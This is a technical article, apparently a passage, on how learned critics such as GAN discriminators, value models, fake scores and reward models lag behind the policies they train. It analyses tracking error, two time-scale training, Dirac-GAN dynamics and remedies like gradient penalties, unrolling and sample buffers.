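# Learned critics that fall behind the policy they track

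## What a learned critic is and what it means for it to lag

In machine learning, a critic is a learned model used to train another model, the policy. The policy produces outputs such as images, robot movements or paragraphs of text. The critic gives each output a score or a direction of improvement, which training uses to adjust the policy's parameters. Engineers build critics because they often cannot write a formula for what they want, such as how closely an image resembles a photograph or how much a reader would like an answer. A neural network can learn a workable estimate of either from examples.

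The policy and the critic train together in a loop. The policy generates a batch of samples, and an optimiser fits the critic to those samples and to some outside information, such as real photographs, rewards from a game or people's judgements. The policy then takes a small step in the direction that the critic's output favours, and the loop repeats. After that step the critic lags behind the policy, because it was fitted to samples from the earlier version. If the policy changes quickly or the critic learns slowly, the gap can grow until the critic's output moves the policy in the wrong direction.

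*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) compares the loop in image generation and reinforcement learning, where researchers had developed their stabilising tricks largely independently. In both fields, only the critic has direct access to the outside information. The policy learns from the critic's signal alone, so it has no second source that could reveal an error in that signal.

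### Four kinds of critic

A discriminator is a classifier that takes a sample and outputs the probability that it is real data and not the policy's work. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as one half of the generative adversarial network, or GAN. The other half, the generator, is the policy, and it trains to make the discriminator misclassify. They also derived what the discriminator ought to output. If real data has density $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ at a point $x$, and the generator's samples have density $p_g(x)$ there, the optimal discriminator for that generator is

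$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

The formula for the correct output includes the generator's density, so a discriminator becomes inaccurate as the generator changes unless it is trained further. Where the generator's density equals the data's, the correct output is 0.5. If the generator's next updates cut its density at that point to a quarter of its previous value, the correct output rises to 0.8, but a discriminator without further training still outputs 0.5.

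A value model predicts how much reward the current policy will go on to earn from a given point, such as a position in a game or a half-finished solution to a maths problem. In reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, methods that pair a policy with a value model are called actor-critic methods. Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL*, describe the usual way to train the value model, which is to run the policy, record the reward that followed each point, and minimise the squared difference between that total and the prediction. A strong policy may earn much more reward than a weak one from the same half-finished solution, so the right prediction changes as the policy improves. The effect of a wrong prediction depends on how the algorithm uses it. In some methods the value is only a baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from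 the observed reward to reduce noise. Pfau and Vinyals point out that even a bad baseline leaves the policy's average direction of improvement correct. Other methods adjust the policy to increase the predicted value itself, so errors in the prediction make the direction of the adjustment wrong.

The fake score comes from work on speeding up diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove it over dozens of steps. Distribution matching distillation trains a fast generator (the policy) to match the output of a slow diffusion model (the teacher) in one or a few steps. Its loss is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of their log density under the first minus their log density under the second. It is zero only when the two distributions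 are the same. *Spectral Amplitude Purification in Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation* (2026) writes the loss this way, with the generator's distribution first and the teacher's second.

Nobody can compute the generator's density directly, but training does not need it. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (Yin, Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gradient of the loss depends only on the difference between two scores, where a score is the gradient of a log-density with respect to the sample. The frozen teacher supplies one score. An auxiliary diffusion model, trained on the generator's own images, supplies the other, called the fake score. At its optimum, the auxiliary model recovers the current generator's distribution (*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, 2026), but the next generator update changes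 that distribution.

A reward model scores the policy's outputs as people would. It is trained on preference labels. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and the model learns to give that answer the higher score. Changing the policy doesn't change which of two answers a person prefers, but it does change which answers the model has to score accurately. The labels cover the kinds of answer the policy was producing when people labelled them. After more training, the policy produces other kinds, perhaps longer or in a different style, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

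This difference determines which remedies are possible. A reward model that scored every possible text correctly would never need refitting, so in principle a broad enough set of labels could prevent the problem. A discriminator, a value model or a fake score would still need refitting, however much data it had from earlier policies, because the function it has to compute changes with the policy. These models are easier to refit in one respect, because the algorithm already has the real images, the rewards or the generator's output that it needs to train them on fresh samples. A reward model needs new judgements from people, or from something that stands in for them.

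### The best-response critic and the tracking error

Pfau and Vinyals describe GANs and actor-critic methods as bilevel problems, in which training optimises one model with respect to the optimum of another. To study lag, it helps to treat fitting the critic as the inner problem. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\omega$ the critic's. For each $\theta$, the best-response critic $\omega^*(\theta)$ is the one that training would reach if the policy were held fixed. The tracking error, $\|\omega - \omega^*(\theta)\|$, is the distance from the critic in use to the best-response critic for the current policy. Lag is tracking error that arises because the policy changed after the critic was last fitted.

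The idea has precise counterparts in several literatures. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, define $\omega^*(\theta)$ for a value model that is linear in fixed features. They prove, under standard assumptions, that there is a constant $L_*$ with

$$\|\omega^*(\theta_1) - \omega^*(\theta_2)\| \le L_* \|\theta_1 - \theta_2\|,$$

so the best response moves at most $L_*$ times as far as the policy does. Without some such bound the critic would have no hope of following, since a tiny policy step could throw its target anywhere. *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) uses the term "tracking error" for the value model, and *SGMD* (2026), a method for distilling video generators, uses it for the fake score. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation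 in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, define an "exact tracking error" for any fast variable coupled to a slow one: its displacement from the equilibrium that belongs to the slow variable's present value.

A good measure of a reward model's lag is how much its scores on the current policy's outputs differ from those of a model refitted with fresh labels on the same outputs. The distance between the two models' parameters is not very informative.

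### A simple model of lag

Suppose each policy update shifts the best-response critic by a distance $v$, always in the same direction, and each critic update closes a fraction $a$ of the gap. Let $n$ be the update ratio, the number of critic updates for each policy update. In one round the policy's step widens the gap by $v$, and the $n$ critic updates then multiply it by $r = (1-a)^n$. If the gap was $d$ at the end of one round, it is $r(d + v)$ at the end of the next. It stops changing when $d = r(d+v)$, which gives the steady lag

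$$d = \frac{v\,r}{1-r}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and one critic update per policy update, the steady lag is $9v$, so the critic trails by the equivalent of nine policy updates. Five critic updates reduce the lag to about $1.44v$, and ten to about $0.54v$. The first four extra updates therefore remove about $7.6v$ of lag, and the next five only $0.9v$. Starting with a perfectly fitted critic delays the lag only briefly, because at $n = 1$ the gap reaches nine tenths of its final size within 22 policy updates. Slowing the policy also reduces the lag, which is proportional to $v$. But to match the effect of five critic updates, the policy's steps must shrink about sixfold, and the policy then needs about six times as many steps to cover the same distance.

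Work on optimisation with moving targets arrives at the same expressions. *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities* (Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán, 2024) covers any algorithm whose every update multiplies the distance to the current solution by at most $C$. It bounds the total squared error by the total squared movement of the solution, divided by $(1-C)^2$, plus a term for the starting error. Steady drift with $C = r$ reaches that bound, with a gap of $v/(1-r)$ just after the target moves. *A Class of Prediction-Correction Methods for Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (Simonetto, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2015) allows several correction steps per movement of the target. To leading order, its general bound is twice the steady-lag formula, and the factor of two comes from an extra step that extrapolates where the optimum is heading. When the target changes little between samples,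 this step makes the error fall with the square of the sampling interval instead of in proportion to it. Simonetto and colleagues assume strongly convex problems, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Training a neural-network critic is not guaranteed to be such a problem, so the formula is a guide to proportions, not a forecast.

The model also takes the policy's path as given, whereas in real training the critic steers the policy, so the critic's error changes the path it has to track. A one-dimensional example with a fake score as the critic shows the effect. The generator produces a bell curve with mean $m$, and the teacher's curve has the same width and mean $\mu$. The difference between the fake score and the teacher's score is then proportional to $\hat m - \mu$, where $\hat m$ is the fake score's estimate of $m$. If $\hat m$ still lags when $m$ reaches $\mu$, the difference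 is not zero, and the update pushes the generator past its target. The fake score then catches up, the push reverses, and the generator swings back. If both learn at constant rates in continuous time, these swings appear whenever the fake score's rate is less than four times the rate at which the generator would approach the teacher with a perfect critic. The swings die out in this example, but they need not in general. In a small adversarial game with an exact solution, the two models can circle that solution indefinitely.

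### Two time scales

The obvious remedy is to make the critic learn faster than the policy. The theory behind this is older than GANs and comes from stochastic approximation, the study of algorithms that update their variables from noisy observations. *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (Borkar, 1997) analysed pairs of such updates running at different speeds, and *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation* (Borkar and Konda, 1997) treated actor-critic training as an instance of this.

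Borkar (2024) restates the argument in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*. Both step sizes shrink over time, but the policy's shrinks faster, so the ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's tends to zero. The policy then changes so slowly relative to the critic that the critic approaches its best response as if the policy were fixed. Because the critic stays close to that best response, the policy moves as if it had the best-response critic at every step. The pair converges with probability one if the critic has a single stable resting point for each policy, the policy has a single stable resting point once the best response is substituted in, and both variables stay bounded.

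The advantage of training the critic and policy simultaneously is that the critic never has to start over. Wu and colleagues compare this scheme with earlier analyses in which the critic re-estimates the value from scratch before every policy update. In those analyses, bringing the squared gradient of the policy's objective down to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, while simultaneous training takes about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a hundred million samples compared with a hundred thousand. Goodfellow and colleagues used similar but less formal reasoning. Their convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at each step, but their algorithm takes only a few discriminator steps, on the grounds that these keep the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly.

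It is less clear how far the theorem applies in practice. A neural network's loss can have many resting points, which is one of the situations that led Borkar to extend the theory, and practical training often holds step sizes constant, so their ratio never tends to zero. Larger critic steps also reduce the error from the policy's drift but increase the error from noise. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, the critic's steps shrink as $t^{-\nu}$ and the policy's as $t^{-\sigma}$, with $\sigma$ the larger. The critic's average squared error then contains a term of order $t^{-2(\sigma-\nu)}$ from drift and a term of order $t^{-\nu}\log t$ from noise. The drift term is the square of the ratio of the two step sizes, which is also what the steady-lag formula gives when $a$ is small. Wu and colleagues balance the two terms by setting $\sigma = 3/5$ and $\nu = 2/5$, and *Non-asymptotic Convergence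 Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* finds the same three-to-two ratio.

Madhusudanarao and Singh show that with constant step sizes, noise acting through the curvature of the update rule leaves a bias that averaging over time does not remove. They also show that part of this bias grows in proportion to the fast variable's step size. Extra critic updates at an unchanged step size, each on fresh samples, reduce lag without raising the noise as a larger step would. But they take more computing time, and *SGMD* identifies this trade-off as the practical bottleneck in distilling video generators.

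### Lag, misfit and stale data

A best-response critic can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues call this error $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$, the root-mean-square gap between the policy's true value and the best-response critic's prediction. It is a separate term in their final bound, and no number of training steps removes it. Misfit is the error that remains when the policy stops changing. It can come from too small a network, too little data, or an objective that rewards the wrong thing. More critic updates do not fix misfit and may make it worse, since Goodfellow and colleagues warn that training a discriminator to completion on a finite dataset leads to overfitting. A refit test distinguishes lag from misfit by freezing the policy and training the critic to convergence, which removes only the lag.

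Stale data is a different problem with a confusingly similar name. Large reinforcement-learning systems often collect experience on some machines while others update the policy, so the data comes from an older version of the policy than the one in training. Liu and colleagues note that in IMPALA, a distributed system of this kind, the collecting policy can be tens or hundreds of updates behind. The current policy may then give almost no probability to the actions in the data, which makes the gradients of their log-probabilities extremely large. Liu and colleagues redesigned the system so that the delay is always exactly one update.

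*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) calls the mismatch "policy lag" and divides it into two parts. Backward lag is already there when an update phase begins, and forward lag builds up as the policy takes repeated steps on the same batch. One of the paper's test beds is GRPO, which trains language models to reason by grading each answer against other answers to the same question, without a learned value model. Stale data can therefore do harm even without a critic. Conversely, a critic that gets too few updates lags even in a fully synchronised run where every sample is fresh.

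The two problems meet when a critic trains on stale samples and so fits an older policy, but this can be avoided. Pfau and Vinyals observe that a critic of individual actions can learn from a replay buffer, a store of what the policy did in the past, whereas the policy cannot reuse the critic's old gradients, because they applied to different actions. For each stored action, such a critic estimates the reward that would follow if the current policy took over from there, so it can use old data to evaluate the current policy. Many of these methods also keep a deliberately outdated copy of the critic, called the target network, to keep the critic's training targets steady.

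## A two-parameter adversarial game that can be solved exactly

Nobody can write down where training will take a GAN with millions of parameters, so in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied one small enough to solve. Their Dirac-GAN has one generator parameter, $\theta$, and one discriminator parameter, $\psi$. Every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D(x) = \psi x$. Training should end with the generator on the data, at $\theta = 0$, and the discriminator flat, at $\psi = 0$.

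The loss, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises, is

$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0),$$

where $f$ is an increasing function. Choosing $f(u) = -\log(1+e^{-u})$ gives the original GAN loss. A high value of $D$ marks a sample as fake in this convention, so the generator moves downhill along the discriminator's line. The second term is constant because the line has height zero at the data whatever its slope, which means that the real data never contribute to the discriminator's gradient. The two gradients are

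$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi} = f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta.$$

With the linear choice $f(u) = u$, they reduce to $\psi$ and $\theta$. Any other $f$ behaves the same way near the equilibrium, up to a constant factor of $f'(0)$, which is one half for the original loss.

### Spirals and orbits

Suppose both players in the linear game update at the same moment with step size $h$:

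$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\psi_k, \qquad \psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + h\theta_k.$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms and leaves $\theta_{k+1}^2 + \psi_{k+1}^2 = (1+h^2)(\theta_k^2 + \psi_k^2)$. The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ at every step, from any starting point. At $h = 0.1$ it grows by about half a percent per step, which compounds to a factor of about 145 over 1,000 steps. The pair spirals outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

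Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. At $h = 0.01$, 10,000 steps cover the same stretch of training, and the distance grows by 65%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is an exact circle. Mescheder and colleagues prove this for every $f$ they allow, not only the linear one. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (2021) attributes the outward spiral to the finite steps and shows that extra loss terms that cancel this drift stabilise the game.

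If the players take turns, so that the discriminator responds to the generator's new position, the quantity $\theta^2 - h\theta\psi + \psi^2$ stays exactly constant, which confines the pair to an ellipse instead of a spiral. Starting from $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$ with $h = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03 forever, so training neither diverges nor converges.

The generator overshoots because the discriminator's slope is a running total of the generator's past positions. As long as $\theta$ is positive, every update adds to the slope, so the slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data and pushes it past. The slope then begins to fall, and by the time it reaches zero, the generator is as far from the data as when it started. A frictionless pendulum obeys the same equations for small swings, with $\psi$ corresponding to speed. Starting the generator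 exactly on the data does not prevent this. At $\theta = 0$ the discriminator receives zero gradient whatever its slope, so any leftover slope remains and pushes the generator away.

### Why a faster discriminator does not help

The usual remedies for a lagging critic, more critic updates or a larger learning rate, do not stop this oscillation, even though it looks like lag. In the linear game with alternating updates, taking $n$ discriminator steps per generator step is equivalent, after rescaling $\psi$, to both players taking one step of size $h\sqrt{n}$. At $h = 0.1$, five discriminator steps shorten each cycle from 63 generator updates to 28, but $\theta$ still swings between roughly 1 and −1. The general result of Mescheder and colleagues implies that, at this step size, training diverges beyond 400 discriminator steps per generator step.

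Raising the discriminator's learning rate by a factor $t$ under simultaneous updates makes the swings grow faster, by a factor of $\sqrt{1+th^2}$ per step. With $t = 5$ and $h = 0.1$, they grow about 39 billion times in 1,000 steps, compared with 145 times at equal rates. Mescheder and colleagues also ran two time-scale training on the game and saw no sign of convergence. *Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lists two time-scale training as locally stable in its table of Dirac-GAN results. That entry cannot be right for the unregularised game, because the eigenvalues that govern motion near the equilibrium are $\pm i\sqrt{t}\,f'(0)$, which have zero real part at every $t$, so the linearised motion does not decay.

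Speeding up the discriminator fails in this game because the discriminator has no single finite best response to catch up with. If $\theta$ is positive, a steeper slope always raises the loss that the discriminator maximises, so its best response is infinitely steep. If $\theta$ is negative, the best response is infinitely steep in the other direction, and at $\theta = 0$ every slope is equally good. When $\theta$ is not zero, a faster discriminator therefore only moves towards infinity faster. The two time-scale theorem does not apply because it requires the critic to have a single stable resting point for each policy, and the steady-lag formula does not apply because it assumes a best response at a finite distance.

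A Wasserstein GAN uses the linear loss and limits the discriminator's slope, say to $|\psi| \le 1$. The best response is then finite, but it jumps from −1 to 1 as $\theta$ changes sign, so an arbitrarily small generator step can move it by 2. Mescheder and colleagues prove that a Wasserstein GAN with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of discriminator steps generally does not converge on this game. They leave open whether it would converge with two time-scale training or with the discriminator kept exactly optimal.

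### A gradient penalty as friction

A gradient penalty adds the friction that the pendulum lacks. It penalizes steep slopes by subtracting $\tfrac{g}{2}\psi^2$ from the discriminator's objective, where $g$ sets the penalty's strength. In the linear game, the best response becomes $\psi^* = \theta/g$, which is finite and unique and changes smoothly with $\theta$. The best response moves $1/g$ times as far as the generator, so the critic has a target it can follow.

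Let the discriminator also learn $t$ times faster than the generator. For small steps, the motion near equilibrium is a combination of terms $e^{xs}$, where $s$ is training time measured in generator learning and $x$ solves

$$x^2 + t g\,x + t = 0.$$

Both roots have a negative real part whenever $g$ and $t$ are positive, so the error decays. Once $t g^2 \ge 4$, the roots are real and the error no longer oscillates. The discriminator closes its gap at rate $tg$, and the generator would approach the data at rate $1/g$ with a perfect critic, so the condition requires the discriminator's rate to be at least four times the generator's, the same factor as in the fake-score example.

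The table gives results for $g = 0.5$ and simultaneous updates with a generator step of $h = 0.01$, starting from $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$. Where $\theta$ and $\psi$ oscillate, the last column refers to the amplitude.

| Discriminator speed $t$ | $t g^2$ | Roots | Generator updates to cut the error to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | $-0.25 \pm 0.97i$ | about 1,900 |
| 4 | 1 | $-1 \pm 1.73i$ | about 480 |
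| 16 | 4 | $-4$ (twice) | about 160 |
| 64 | 16 | $-2.1$ and $-29.9$ | about 220 |

With the penalty in place, a faster discriminator helps a great deal, but only up to a point. At very large $t$, the generator follows the discriminator's best response and converges at rate $1/g = 2$. At $t = 16$, the discriminator still lags a little, and the pair converges faster than it would with a perfect discriminator. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, found the same effect in simulations with the original GAN loss and a penalty of 0.3. A discriminator 8 times faster than the generator oscillated but converged sooner than one 16 times faster, which did not oscillate.

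A very weak penalty is of little practical use because, while the pair oscillates, simultaneous updates shrink the error only if $h$ is smaller than $g$. Otherwise the outward drift exceeds the penalty's damping. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three authors as the Dirac-GAN, attributes failures in simultaneous GAN training mainly to eigenvalues with no real part, as in the unpenalised game, and eigenvalues with a large imaginary part, which, as here, require such a small step size that training becomes very slow.

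The penalty also has to pull the slope towards zero. WGAN-GP, a popular variant of the Wasserstein GAN, penalises the discriminator when its steepness differs from a fixed non-zero value. Mescheder and colleagues show that WGAN-GP does not converge when applied to the Dirac-GAN, because the penalty keeps pushing the slope away from zero, where training should end.

### How much faster is fast enough

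Fiez and Ratliff ask whether some finite ratio of the two learning rates is enough to guarantee convergence. Their answer concerns strict local minmax equilibria, which are points that satisfy three conditions:

- Both players' gradients are zero.
- With the generator fixed, the discriminator is at a local maximum with strictly negative curvature in every direction.
- Once the discriminator's best response is substituted into the loss, the generator is at a local minimum with strictly positive curvature.

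Every strict local minmax equilibrium has a finite ratio $\tau^*$ above which gradient descent-ascent, the simultaneous update rule used above, converges to it from nearby, provided the generator's step is small enough. If the two curvature matrices are invertible but the point is not a strict local minmax equilibrium, no such threshold exists. The paper also proves that if such a non-equilibrium point attracts training at equal learning rates, it becomes unstable beyond some finite ratio. The threshold $\tau^*$ is exact, and the paper computes it as the largest positive real eigenvalue of a matrix built from the second derivatives of the loss.

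Their first example contains a two-parameter game in which speed really is the cure. With its scale constant set to 1, the loss is

$$L(\theta,\psi) = -\tfrac12\theta^2 - \theta\psi - \tfrac14\psi^2.$$

For a fixed critic, the generator's loss has a maximum at $\theta = 0$, so the generator moves away from 0 in either direction. The critic's best response is $\psi^* = -2\theta$, and substituting it turns the generator's loss into $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which has its minimum at 0. If the critic learns at the same rate as the generator, it responds too slowly and the pair moves away from the equilibrium. If it learns more than twice as fast, the pair converges. The divergence is due to lag in the strict sense, because the best-response critic would move the generator toward the equilibrium and only the delay drives it away.

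The theorem does not cover the unpenalised Dirac-GAN, because the discriminator's curvature at equilibrium is zero rather than negative. Any positive penalty makes the equilibrium a strict local minmax point, and Fiez and Ratliff prove that it is then stable at every positive ratio, even when the discriminator is slower than the generator. They extend this result to general GANs under essentially the same assumptions as Mescheder and colleagues. In these penalised GANs, the ratio therefore affects how fast training converges near the equilibrium, but not whether it converges.

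*Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (2023) shows that without strict curvature, two time-scale descent-ascent avoids some legitimate minmax points, and it analyses extragradient as an alternative. In extragradient, both players take a trial step, measure their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. On the linear Dirac-GAN, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1-h^2+h^4}$ at each step, without a penalty or a faster discriminator. At $h = 0.1$ the distance shrinks about 145-fold in 1,000 steps, which is almost exactly the factor by which it grows under ordinary simultaneous updates.

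### From two parameters to large networks

The Dirac-GAN's failure carries over to large networks to the extent that they share its geometry. Its data occupy a single point on a line, and photographs probably occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. If the discriminator slopes steeply in a direction that leads off this surface, training on the real images does not flatten it, just as training on the data at 0 does not flatten $\psi x$. Mescheder and colleagues propose that this explains why GAN training in general is unstable. They prove that a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, measured at the real data or at the generator's samples, makes training converge near an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from them.

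Their image experiments fit this account. On ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, at 128 by 128 pixels, training without a penalty soon collapsed to a narrow range of outputs, while training with a penalty on the real data stayed stable. These runs didn't measure tracking error, so they show that the remedy also works on images, but not that the collapse has the same cause.

WGAN-GP also fails on the Dirac-GAN but works well on images. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may circle the equilibrium closely enough to produce good pictures, or may settle at a kind of equilibrium that the Dirac-GAN is too simple to have. Small changes to the game can create new stable points. For example, with the original GAN loss, replacing the line $\psi x$ with the curve $\psi e^x$ makes training converge without any penalty. This curve is not zero at the data, so the real data now push $\psi$ back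 towards zero. A neural network discriminator may contain features of both kinds, and nobody knows in advance which will dominate.

Nearly all of these guarantees are also local, meaning that they apply only to training that starts close enough to the equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that this neighbourhood could be arbitrarily small and that training outside it may settle into a permanent cycle. Luo and colleagues object that nobody can ensure a real network starts inside it. They add noise whose strength depends on the current parameters and prove that the Dirac-GAN then converges exponentially fast from any starting point, though their proof covers only this small game.

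The game's prediction about speed has held up better than one would expect from its local proofs. Fiez and Ratliff trained image generators with a gradient penalty and discriminator learning rates 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the generator's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a ratio of 4 gave the best image quality and 8 was slightly worse, the same rise and fall as in the table above. The best ratio does not transfer, because it depends on curvatures that no one has measured for a large network.

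## Image GANs: how many discriminator updates per generator update

Researchers choose the update ratio of a large image GAN by experiment, and their choices differ widely. Some update the generator twice for each discriminator update, while others begin training with a hundred discriminator updates for each generator update. Training can fail if the discriminator gets too few updates and lags behind the generator, or if it gets so many that it stops providing a useful gradient.

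In their 2014 algorithm, Goodfellow and colleagues made the number of discriminator steps per generator step, $k$, adjustable because training the discriminator to its optimum each time would have taken too much computation. They used $k = 1$ in their experiments because it required the least computation. Sharma (2023) reports in *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* that Goodfellow's 2016 tutorial on GANs still treated one step for each network as sufficient.

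Other image GANs used more discriminator updates per generator update. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) cites five in work by Miyato and colleagues and two in work by Brock and colleagues. It adds that a small number of discriminator updates, $k$, is sound only for small changes to the generator, and that it is not obvious how to measure the size of a change to a neural network.

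### When the generator gets ahead

Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained for too long without updating the discriminator may turn many random inputs into the same image. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", and the usual name is now mode collapse. A mode is a cluster in the data, such as one kind of image.

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) explains how the generator collapses. A frozen discriminator gives every possible image a fixed score, so the generator's loss is lowest when it produces only the highest-scoring image. Each generator update therefore moves it slightly towards producing only that image. The discriminator then learns to give that image a low score, and the generator moves towards whichever image now scores highest. Depending on how fast the two models change, this cycle may die out or continue forever.

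One experiment showed the cycle on data from eight narrow two-dimensional Gaussians spaced evenly around a circle. The generator and discriminator took turns updating, with equal learning rates. The generator kept moving around the circle from cluster to cluster without settling, and never significantly covered more than one at a time.

Their remedy, called unrolling, computes the generator's gradient through a simulation of the discriminator's next few updates. Let $L(\theta,\psi)$ be the loss that the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises. Starting from the current discriminator $\psi_0 = \psi$, the algorithm simulates $K$ updates of size $\eta$,

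$$\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + \eta\,\frac{\partial L(\theta,\psi_k)}{\partial \psi_k},$$

and the generator minimises $L(\theta, \psi_K)$. Because $\psi_K$ depends on $\theta$, the gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{dL(\theta,\psi_K)}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L(\theta,\psi_K)}{\partial \psi_K}\,\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}.$$

The first term of the generator's gradient treats the simulated discriminator as fixed, and the second accounts for how the discriminator's simulated updates depend on the generator. If the generator concentrates on one point, the simulated discriminator lowers that point's score, which raises the generator's loss and discourages the move. After the generator's step, the algorithm discards the simulation and gives the real discriminator one ordinary update. With ten simulated updates, the generator spread over all eight clusters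 and stayed there.

The linear Dirac-GAN shows why this works. Its loss is $\theta\psi$ plus a constant, and $K$ simulated updates change the discriminator's slope from $\psi$ to $\psi + K\eta\theta$. The generator's gradient changes from $\psi$ to $\psi + 2K\eta\theta$, and the added part pulls $\theta$ towards zero, like friction. Half of this pull comes from the first gradient term, which uses the updated slope, and half from the second, which accounts for that slope's dependence on $\theta$. With simultaneous updates, step sizes of 0.1 and $K = 10$, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 10% per update, or by 4.6% without the second term. If the discriminator actually took the ten steps, the pair would only circle faster.

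Metz and colleagues also varied the lag. On the eight clusters, the second term initially made no difference, probably because the discriminator was already close to its optimum at every generator step. When they took five generator steps per discriminator step, training needed five simulated updates with the second term and ten without it, the same factor of two as in the linear game. In another test, they trained the generator against five saved copies of the discriminator at once. Training became less stable as the interval between copies grew, and at long intervals the generator's output left the plotted area entirely. They suggest that each copy is accurate only in the region where it was trained, and that the generator exploits the errors elsewhere because an old copy cannot correct them. This is unusually direct evidence that delay does harm, though on a very small problem.

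On a harder dataset, some of unrolling's benefit may come from correcting misfit instead of lag. Each image in the dataset combined three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 modes. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator covered an average of 31 modes without unrolling and 327 with ten simulated updates. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the figures were 628 and 817. Metz and colleagues think that unrolling in effect increases the discriminator's capacity, and their larger models covered all 1,000 modes without it. Unrolling also increases the computation needed for each training step in proportion to $K$.

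### Buffers of past samples

Even a discriminator that follows the generator closely may lose the ability to reject older fakes if it trains only on the latest samples. The generator can then go back to producing those older fakes.

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) describe how old flaws can return in a generator's images in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*. Their generator, called a refiner, makes computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs. Another network then trains on the refined pictures to estimate where a person is looking. To keep old flaws from returning, they kept a buffer of past refined images. Half of the fake images in each discriminator batch came from the current refiner and half from the buffer. New images then replaced a random part of the buffer.

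The gaze estimator's average error on real photographs was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Without the buffer, the refined images also had visible flaws around the corners of the eyes. A network trained on the original rendered images had an error of 11.2 degrees, so refining the images without a buffer was worse than not refining them.

The buffer also changes what the discriminator learns. Its optimal output becomes

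$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \tfrac12 p_g(x) + \tfrac12 p_{\text{past}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{past}}$ is the density of images in the buffer. Suppose the current generator matches the data exactly at some point where its earlier versions produced nothing. The correct output for the current generator is 0.5, but the buffer raises it to 0.67. The discriminator is therefore slightly wrong about the present so that it stays right about the past. This error disappears if the generator settles, because the buffer then fills with samples like the current ones.

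Shrivastava and colleagues updated the refiner more often than the discriminator. They used two refiner updates per discriminator update for pictures of hands, and their paper gives both two and fifty for eyes. The refiner's loss also included a penalty for changing the rendered image too much. That probably limited how far the refiner could move between discriminator updates, making it safer to update the discriminator less often.

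### When the discriminator gets ahead

In the original GAN, the generator minimises the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, where $G(z)$ is the image it makes from random input $z$. Early in training, the generator's images are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them, so this loss is nearly flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same solution but a stronger gradient at the start.

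Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that a discriminator can separate real from generated images perfectly and leave the generator with no gradient. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can produce only a set of images with at most 100 dimensions, inside a space with thousands of pixel values. Real photographs lie on a thin surface in the same space, and the overlap between the two is almost always negligible. Some discriminator can therefore output 1 on the real images and 0 on the generated ones while being flat around nearly all of them. They also proved that if an imperfect discriminator's values and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one's, the gradient of the original loss is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's output depends on its parameters.

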